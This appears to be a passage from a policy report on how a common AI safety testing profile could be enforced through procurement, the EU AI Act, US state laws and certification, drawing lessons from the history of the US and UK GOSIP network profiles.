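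A supplier that depends on one type of government customer has more to lose by refusing. Since 2002, American policy has required agencies to choose evaluated products when they buy commercial security technology for national security systems. Many of those evaluations use the Common Criteria's protection profiles. A firewall maker that refuses evaluation risks losing those customers altogether to a rival that accepts it.

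Agencies could refuse too, so a purchasing rule for AI would have to avoid the loopholes in US-GOSIP. An agency that decided the profile did not apply should have to publish that decision, just as it would publish a waiver. The rule should also cover use, because an agency could buy a conforming chatbot and then switch off its filters, much as an agency could buy OSI products and never use them.

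In his slides, Medin recommended giving agencies more freedom but holding them accountable for "end effects, not check off items". For a chatbot, that could mean asking an agency to file the developer's certificate and also report harmful answers the chatbot gives in use. Users seldom report such answers, so the agency would have to look for them itself.

### European law

A law can bind developers no matter who their customers are. The European Union's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act gives technical documents legal weight in two ways.

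For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that systems following it meet the requirements it covers. A developer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance with the law another way, which costs money and makes the outcome less certain.

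The presumption alone would not make developers choose a profile. A product that conformed only to the base standard would get the same presumption, and its developer could still use every option the profile rules out. To favour the profile, the Commission would have to list the profile and leave out the base standard.

The Commission can also take the stronger step of writing its own "common specifications" if suitable harmonised standards do not exist. If it adopted a profile in this form, developers that did not follow it would have to justify that their alternative was at least equivalent.

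Late standards have been as much of a problem for the EU as late products were for US-GOSIP. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments moved the date for standalone systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026). The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU only gained time. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the law still requires too much of high-risk systems (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). In late November 2026, about a year before the new deadline, the standards were still in development. That month the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

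General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act with its own code of practice. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. When the Commission published a list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a number of smaller companies had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign any of the code.

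The safety chapter does some of what a profile would do. Every signatory has to assess the same four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The Seoul commitments left companies to draw up their own lists. But the safety chapter doesn't set a common risk threshold. Each signatory decides how much risk it will accept and explains why, so two companies can sign the same chapter and release models with different levels of risk.

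Although Meta refused to sign, it still has to demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, and the Commission has said that it may ask companies in that position for more information. A developer of general-purpose AI that breaches the Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories also face scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents.

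### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed mainly at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, compared the three laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

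| Law | Main duties | Deadline or date to note |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | 15 days to report an incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the others, with a yearly independent audit | Audits begin in 2028 |

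California's law lets developers choose their own thresholds and tests. A company must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how it takes account of national and international standards. New York's law also relies on a framework that the developer writes. Under both laws, one company could test its model with ten attempts per request while another company used one, as long as each published its method and followed it.

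California can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework, which may encourage vague promises. A company that promises ten test attempts and makes nine faces more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate testing". A profile would remove that incentive by requiring every company to make the same ten attempts.

Illinois could benefit most from a profile. An auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework can find out whether it kept its promises, but not whether two developers promised the same thing. If auditors used a common profile for the parts that all developers' frameworks share, such as tests of how models respond to harmful requests, their reports would be comparable. A legislature could also accept conformance to the profile as one way for a developer to meet part of its legal duty, as the EU does with harmonised standards.

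None of the three laws currently penalises a developer for refusing a profile, and the fines for breaking the laws' own duties are small for the companies concerned. In California and New York, the duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation costs such a developer up to $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue, so the company might reasonably worry more about the publicity. Smaller developers of frontier models don't have to publish a framework, even if their models are just as capable, though California does require them to report critical incidents, publish basic information about their models and protect whistleblowers.

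### Certificates, insurers and customers

Certification can work without a law if buyers look for the certificate. The Wi-Fi mark succeeded partly because customers who ignored it might buy a card that didn't connect. AI certificates have so far not given buyers a similar check on the product. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, for how it manages AI, but the auditor does not decide how often its chatbot may give a harmful answer. A developer could therefore display an ISO certificate while refusing to adopt a safety profile, and many customers might not notice the difference.

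Business customers have more reason than individuals to ask developers to use the profile. Mills notes that under the EU's AI Act a company that uses a high-risk system can't pass all its legal responsibility to the supplier. A bank that uses AI to assess loans might therefore insist on a completed conformance statement, and a developer that refused would lose the bank's business. A small customer has little influence on a large developer, but cloud companies that sell access to many developers' models could require the profile for every model they list. A developer that refused would then lose far more business. Cloud companies might hesitate to require it if they also develop models or depend on one popular supplier.

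Insurers can charge a company more, or refuse to cover it, when they can't judge its risk. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and offers insurance alongside audits against it. This approach is better suited to companies that use AI than to the largest developers, which can afford to pay for many losses themselves. Insurers also base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If a chatbot helps someone write a fraudulent email and no court holds the developer responsible, the victim's loss doesn't affect the developer's premium. Insurance would therefore be most useful for harms that already lead to successful claims, and a profile's writers could not rely on it for other harms.

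### Would a binding profile favour large firms?

Meeting a fixed requirement costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. Mills reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs for certain high-risk systems. The higher figure is about 8 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns €500,000 a year, but 0.008 per cent for one that earns €500 million. A profile's costs would differ because they depend mostly on the tests, but the larger firm would also find it easier to run 20,000 or 40,000 requests through a model and score the answers.

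Large companies can also influence the text, since they can afford to send experts to every meeting. Russell describes how IBM's representatives steered OSI discussions towards the company's interests, and quotes another participant, who recalled that IBM played the quarrelling delegates "like a violin". The ombudswoman's request for transparency therefore matters in practice, because outsiders need to know who proposed a threshold before they can judge whether it suits one company's model.

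Governments can reduce the costs without exempting small developers. They could pay for the test suite and the scorer, and give small companies free time at an approved laboratory. An exemption based on revenue, like those in California and New York that excuse smaller developers from publishing a framework, is simpler. But it leaves a gap, because a model that anyone can download is no safer when its developer is small. Small companies may also benefit from a common profile, because without one each large customer can send them a different questionnaire, and they have fewer staff to answer it.

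Opening the committee to more people would reduce the influence of large companies, but Russell thinks openness slowed OSI down. A compromise would be to publish every draft and comment but let a small group with no financial interest in the outcome make the final decision. Developers could still point out requirements that don't work.

The other objection is that a binding profile could preserve a bad test. FIPS 192 tied agencies to a 1992 standard just as the Web made it unnecessary, and an AI profile written around a poor scorer could likewise tie developers to that scorer. Letting developers run additional tests, but not substitute them for the required one, would partly solve the problem. A company with limited staff will still put more work into the test that determines whether it can sell its model, even if its own researchers have a better one.

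A legislature should not make every part of a profile compulsory at once. Tests of whether a chatbot refuses specific requests for fraud or malware are already fairly well developed, and scorers agree more about fraud than about most other harms. Tests of whether a model would evade human oversight are much less settled. Requiring only the refusal tests at first would give developers a common minimum now, while assessors could continue to investigate oversight with whatever methods they found most useful.

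## Revising the profile and limiting rival profiles

Developers can follow different requirements even when a profile is compulsory, because another government or industry can write a second profile of the same standard. Profiles also change, so two developers can cite the same profile but mean different editions. Network buyers met both problems. Britain and the United States each wrote their own profile of the same OSI standards, called GOSIP, and products that conformed to different GOSIPs could not always connect.

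### The British profile

The CCTA produced its first outline of UK-GOSIP in August 1986. About 150 volunteers from government departments and the computer trade worked on the profile, and the CCTA issued version 3.0 in March 1988, according to the European Commission's newsletter. It chose that number to show that UK-GOSIP was in line with version 3.0 of two industrial profiles, from General Motors and Boeing, so the number is a poor guide to how many editions came before.

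UK-GOSIP was a recommendation, but European decision 87/95/EEC required most public bodies to use OSI standards in their purchases. The profile gave them a practical way to do so. Its purchasing handbook included a blank conformance statement that could define what the supplier had to deliver under a binding contract. The CCTA recommended accepting suppliers' own test results during bidding if the suppliers had used recognised tools, and paying for independent tests only once a system was installed.

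Tech Monitor reported that version 3.1 filled four volumes and added directories and more functions for electronic mail. By the time version 4 appeared in 1991, suppliers were complaining about buyers, especially local councils, who demanded everything in the profile whether they needed it or not. "We almost mis-sold it," Stephen Harrison of the CCTA told Tech Monitor. The agency split version 4 into a detailed specification for suppliers and a separate guide for buyers, which warned that buying OSI products required technical knowledge.

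### Two ways to run a network

In 1988 the British and American profiles seemed close. The CCTA expected formal alignment with US-GOSIP that May, and Tech Monitor later described the two as compatible. Version 4 still left many differences unresolved, most importantly in how a network carries data.

This was the old dispute over whether networks should be connection-oriented, using virtual circuits, or connectionless, using datagrams. A computer designed for a connection-oriented network may have no software for recovering lost packets, so it can't simply move to a connectionless one.

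US-GOSIP made the connectionless method compulsory and, from version 2, offered the connection-oriented method as an optional extra. UK-GOSIP specified both, according to ITWissen's glossary entry *government open systems interconnection profile (GOSIP U.K.)*. With version 4, the CCTA told buyers to decide which method suited most of their networks and stick to it. These accounts are second-hand, but neither mentions a method that every British product had to support. Two departments could therefore follow the CCTA's advice, make opposite choices and both conform to UK-GOSIP.

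The CCTA saw little prospect of full harmonisation with the Americans because it thought each method had its advantages. Existing plans probably mattered too, since by 1991 a single method would have required one country to change what it was already telling people to buy. Guidelines for British universities specified the connection-oriented method even on local Ethernets, according to software notes from ERCC, Edinburgh's regional computing centre. A 1981 paper in the archive of the IETF, the Internet's standards body, noted that the draft OSI model also assumed that computers needed a connection to exchange data, and argued for connectionless transmission as a complement.

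Buyers who needed to link the two kinds of system had to find equipment that supported both methods or connect the systems through a relay, a device that passes data from one network to the other. In the second part of TR 10000, ISO/IEC sorted profiles for moving data into groups and listed which groups could work together. US-GOSIP's compulsory combination, transport class 4 over a connectionless network, is group TA. Groups TB to TE use connection-oriented networks but require different transport classes.

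| Two products | Can they exchange data? |
|---|---|
| Both in TA, on different kinds of cable | Yes, through an ordinary OSI relay if necessary |
| One in TA, one in any of TB to TE | Only through a relay that falls outside OSI |
| One in TB (classes 0, 2 and 4), one in TD (class 0) | Yes, though the choice of class may be limited |
| One in TD (class 0), one in TE (class 2) | No ISO/IEC work planned to connect them |

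British and American buyers would have needed the relay in the second row. In 1995 ISO/IEC still listed that relay's place in the scheme as "for further study", and warned that many proposed relays of this type raised unresolved questions about security and data integrity. Version 4 of UK-GOSIP included initial specifications for local bridges that could handle both methods, but such bridges don't necessarily translate one kind of traffic into the other.

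Britain also had to fit in with EPHOS, a European purchasing handbook that the Commission published at the request of member states (CORDIS's *European Procurement Handbook for Open Systems (EPHOS)*). Buyers who departed from it had to explain why. According to Tech Monitor, the CCTA said that EPHOS worked at a higher level than UK-GOSIP and that the two might merge in four or five years. Version 4 was the last UK-GOSIP, and the American requirement ended in 1995.

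### ISO's catalogue of profiles

ISO and IEC tried to control rival profiles by giving each one a unique identifier. In TA51, the T means the profile provides a connection between the two end computers, the A means it does so over a connectionless network, and 51 is the code for an Ethernet-type cable. A buyer can tell from the letters that TA51 will work with TA53, which runs on a token ring, but not directly with TC51, even though TC51 uses the same cable as TA51.

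They also wanted profile writers to agree with one another before submitting anything. Regional workshops in Europe, North America and Asia did much of this work. About 40 organisations attended the European workshop's first technical meeting in March 1988. Each international profile then had to state how far its writers had harmonised it with others.

The number of profiles to allow was a matter of judgement. ISO/IEC warned that users would be unlikely to agree on one if there were too many similar profiles, but that if there were too few, each might keep so many options that it "accomplishes little in the way of selection and simplification". UK-GOSIP had too few profiles for networks, since a single profile covered two incompatible methods. Splitting it in two would have made the choice between methods visible, but systems using different methods would still have been unable to connect.

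The catalogue had the same limitation. ISO and IEC based their groups partly on work that existing organisations had started, so they recorded the split between the two methods without ending it. US-GOSIP's compulsory method did more to prevent divergence, at least among its own users.

### Where AI profiles overlap

NIST may soon have at least three profiles that apply to the same product. Its planned profile for critical infrastructure could cover agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, with "tested and verified guardrails", according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). NIST's Cyber AI Profile would also apply to these agents, because using AI for defence is one of its three tasks. If the agent is built on a language model, it also falls under the Generative AI Profile. If a water company buys such an agent, its insurer might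 also ask for an audit against the private standard AIUC-1.

None of the three NIST documents sets a pass mark, so they can't set conflicting ones, but they could give the same work different priorities. NIST has asked the standards community which existing standards and policies the infrastructure profile should align with. This resembles ISO's agreement before submission, and aligning the profile is much easier now than after each industry has bought products and trained auditors.

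Governments are also cooperating on how to run tests, since the international guidance on benchmarks builds on NIST's draft. They agree less about what to test for. The White House told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework, while the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias that could lead to discrimination. A developer can follow both texts by checking for bias, but one that follows only the American text might never do so.

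A developer can often satisfy two profiles by meeting the stricter one. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will normally also meet California's limit of 15 days. This doesn't work when the profiles penalise opposite mistakes. Suppose one country's profile fails a chatbot that explains how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, and another's fails a chatbot that refuses to explain it. No single model could pass both. The developer would have to sell a different version in each country, and users could no longer tell from the common base standard what to expect.

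Published mappings help find overlaps, but most only match topics. In 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a mapping between NIST's framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. Prandi and colleagues later matched benchmark questions to the risks in the EU's code of practice. A buyer can't tell from either mapping whether a pass under one text predicts a pass under the other. Khan and Hadfield-Menell came closer to answering that question by comparing how five safety benchmarks ranked the same models. The rankings agreed closely for fraud but barely for privacy.

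An AI catalogue could follow ISO's grouping by putting two test suites in the same group only if their results are comparable. An identifier's letters could stand for the definition of an unsafe answer and the rule for scoring repeated attempts, and its digits for the language or type of product. English and French suites could then share a group if testers had shown they were equally difficult.

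Some results could be converted between groups, but often in only one direction. A tester who made ten attempts at each request can work out a single-attempt result from the same records, but the reverse isn't possible because the result for ten attempts depends on whether the model keeps failing on the same requests. If the tester has kept the model's answers, a second scorer can grade them without running the model again. Results can't be converted if they depend on answers to requests that nobody made.

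To limit rivals, governments could agree on one compulsory suite and let each country or industry add tests to it, as US-GOSIP let agencies add protocols. Anyone proposing a new profile would have to explain why adding tests to the suite was not enough. A profile for medical chatbots could probably justify separate tests of medical advice, but the fact that a different ministry wrote it would not be enough to justify a second general list of fraud requests.

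### Editions, errata and the 18-month transition

Even when there is only one profile, developers can diverge while it is being revised. The new protocols in version 2 of US-GOSIP took effect six months after NIST published it and became compulsory in new purchases a year later, though agencies could ask for them sooner. Each version had to include everything from the previous ones, so that buyers could find every protocol's compliance date in one document.

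Corrections to version 1, by contrast, applied at once. Two of them deleted requirements, including one that mail systems be able to route messages by a person's name, so they did not affect products that already conformed. Another replaced the format of network addresses, which could affect existing products. NIST promised not to make such corrections without strong support from suppliers.

An AI profile would need a narrower definition of an erratum. Deleting a safety requirement would allow products that had failed it to pass, and a small change to the scorer's instructions could change a product's result. Before publishing a correction, the profile's maintainers could rescore stored answers from several models. If any model's result changed between pass and fail, the correction would have to wait for a new edition. Developers should be able to point out mistakes, but a veto would let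 a company block a correction that would make its own model fail.

ISO and IEC distinguished between a new edition of a profile and a new profile. If a later base standard significantly changed what a product could do, the profile based on it could get its own identifier. In OSI's directory standard, for example, identifiers for profiles of the 1988 edition begin with ADI, and those for profiles of the 1993 edition begin with ADY. Both sets stayed current, and the newer profiles had to cover how the two would work together. An AI profile could likewise require each new edition to specify which of its results can be compared with the old ones.

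The CCTA planned to update UK-GOSIP module by module after version 4, which would let it add a new network technology without reissuing the whole profile. But if an AI profile had five modules, such as the list of harms, the requests, the scorer, the protocol and the pass rule, and both the old and new editions of each were valid, developers could conform in 2⁵ = 32 ways. One dated edition of the whole profile would avoid this. Version 4 of UK-GOSIP also marked some specifications as "interim", meaning that departments could buy the products but should expect changes. That label would suit tests of whether a model evades oversight, which developers could run and report without a pass mark until the method is stable.

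A transition of 18 months would be far too long for AI models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 75 days later on 5 August, and Opus 4.5 111 days after that on 24 November. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 97 days later on 12 November, and GPT-5.2 29 days after that on 11 December. The four gaps average 78 days, and at that pace a company would release about seven models in 18 months. By November 2026, 18 months after Opus 4, Kelly and colleagues were reporting results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If a new edition of a safety profile had come out the same day as Opus 4, with an 18-month transition, Anthropic could have released every Opus model up to 5.5 under the old edition.

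Network suppliers needed the time to build new products, and agencies needed it to plan purchases that would last for years. A chatbot developer mainly has to run the new tests and, if the chatbot fails, retrain it or adjust its filters. Three months might be enough for a new set of test requests, though a requirement for a new kind of safeguard could take longer.

The number of editions valid at once depends on how often they appear and how long the transition lasts. With a new edition every year and an 18-month transition, two editions would be valid for half of each year and three for the other half. A three-month transition would leave a single valid edition for nine months of the year. More frequent editions would keep the requests fresher, but small developers would spend more of their time retesting.

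### Replacing requests without losing comparability

Maintainers have to replace test requests that models may have learned. They have less reason to replace a saturated request, meaning one that every model handles correctly. It no longer helps to rank models, but it still tests conformance because a later version of a model could fail it. Maintainers could keep a sample of the saturated requests and replace the rest with harder ones.

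Replacing a fifth of the test suite can change which developers pass. Suppose edition 2 of the example profile keeps 800 of the original 1,000 requests and adds 200 harder ones. Two developers sell identical models, which fail on 0.2 per cent of the original requests and would fail on 2 per cent of the new ones. Under the strict rule, a model may fail on no more than four requests.

| | Developer citing edition 1 | Developer citing edition 2 |
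|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 1,000 | 800 |
| New requests | 0 | 200 |
| Expected failures | 2 | 5.6 |
| Chance of passing | 95% | 34% |

These chances assume that failures are independent. A buyer could easily see one developer pass and the other fail, and wrongly conclude that the first model is safer. If the new requests are easier, the buyer could make the opposite mistake. The conformance statement and the public register should therefore give the edition beside every result, along with the number of failures on the 800 shared requests, which buyers can compare directly.

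The maintainers can reduce the problem by checking the difficulty of new requests before they publish an edition. They could run the old and new requests on several downloadable models with unchanging weights, all trained before anyone wrote the new requests. If those models fail much more often on the new requests, the maintainers can choose different ones or announce that the requirement has become stricter. During the transition, developers could run both editions on the same model, which would show how much of any change in results comes from the test.

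### Retesting after an update

Developers also change their products between editions. The right amount of retesting depends on whether a change can affect what the model writes.

| Change | Retest for the example profile |
|---|---|
| Further training, or storing the weights at lower precision | Full suite |
| New standing instructions, or a new tool such as web search | Full suite |
| New filters only | Run the new filters on the stored requests and unfiltered answers |
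| New edition of the profile | New requests; rescore stored answers if the scorer changed |

The third row saves the most work, because filters that only block requests or answers don't change the model's own replies. This shortcut requires the tester to have kept the answers from before filtering, and it would not work for a filter that rewrites a user's request before the model sees it. Changes to standing instructions can affect every reply, even though they look as minor as filter changes.

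Full retests would be expensive if new models came out as often as they did in 2025. If each retest of the imaginary chatbot takes 40,000 answers, a new model every 78 days would require about 187,000 answers a year. A large developer could automate most of this. A smaller one might release fewer updates, including safety fixes, so the profile should let a developer install an urgent fix at once and complete the retest within a few weeks.

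A product's register entry should lapse when the developer withdraws the tested version. Otherwise the register could still list the product as conforming after the developer releases an untested model under the same name.
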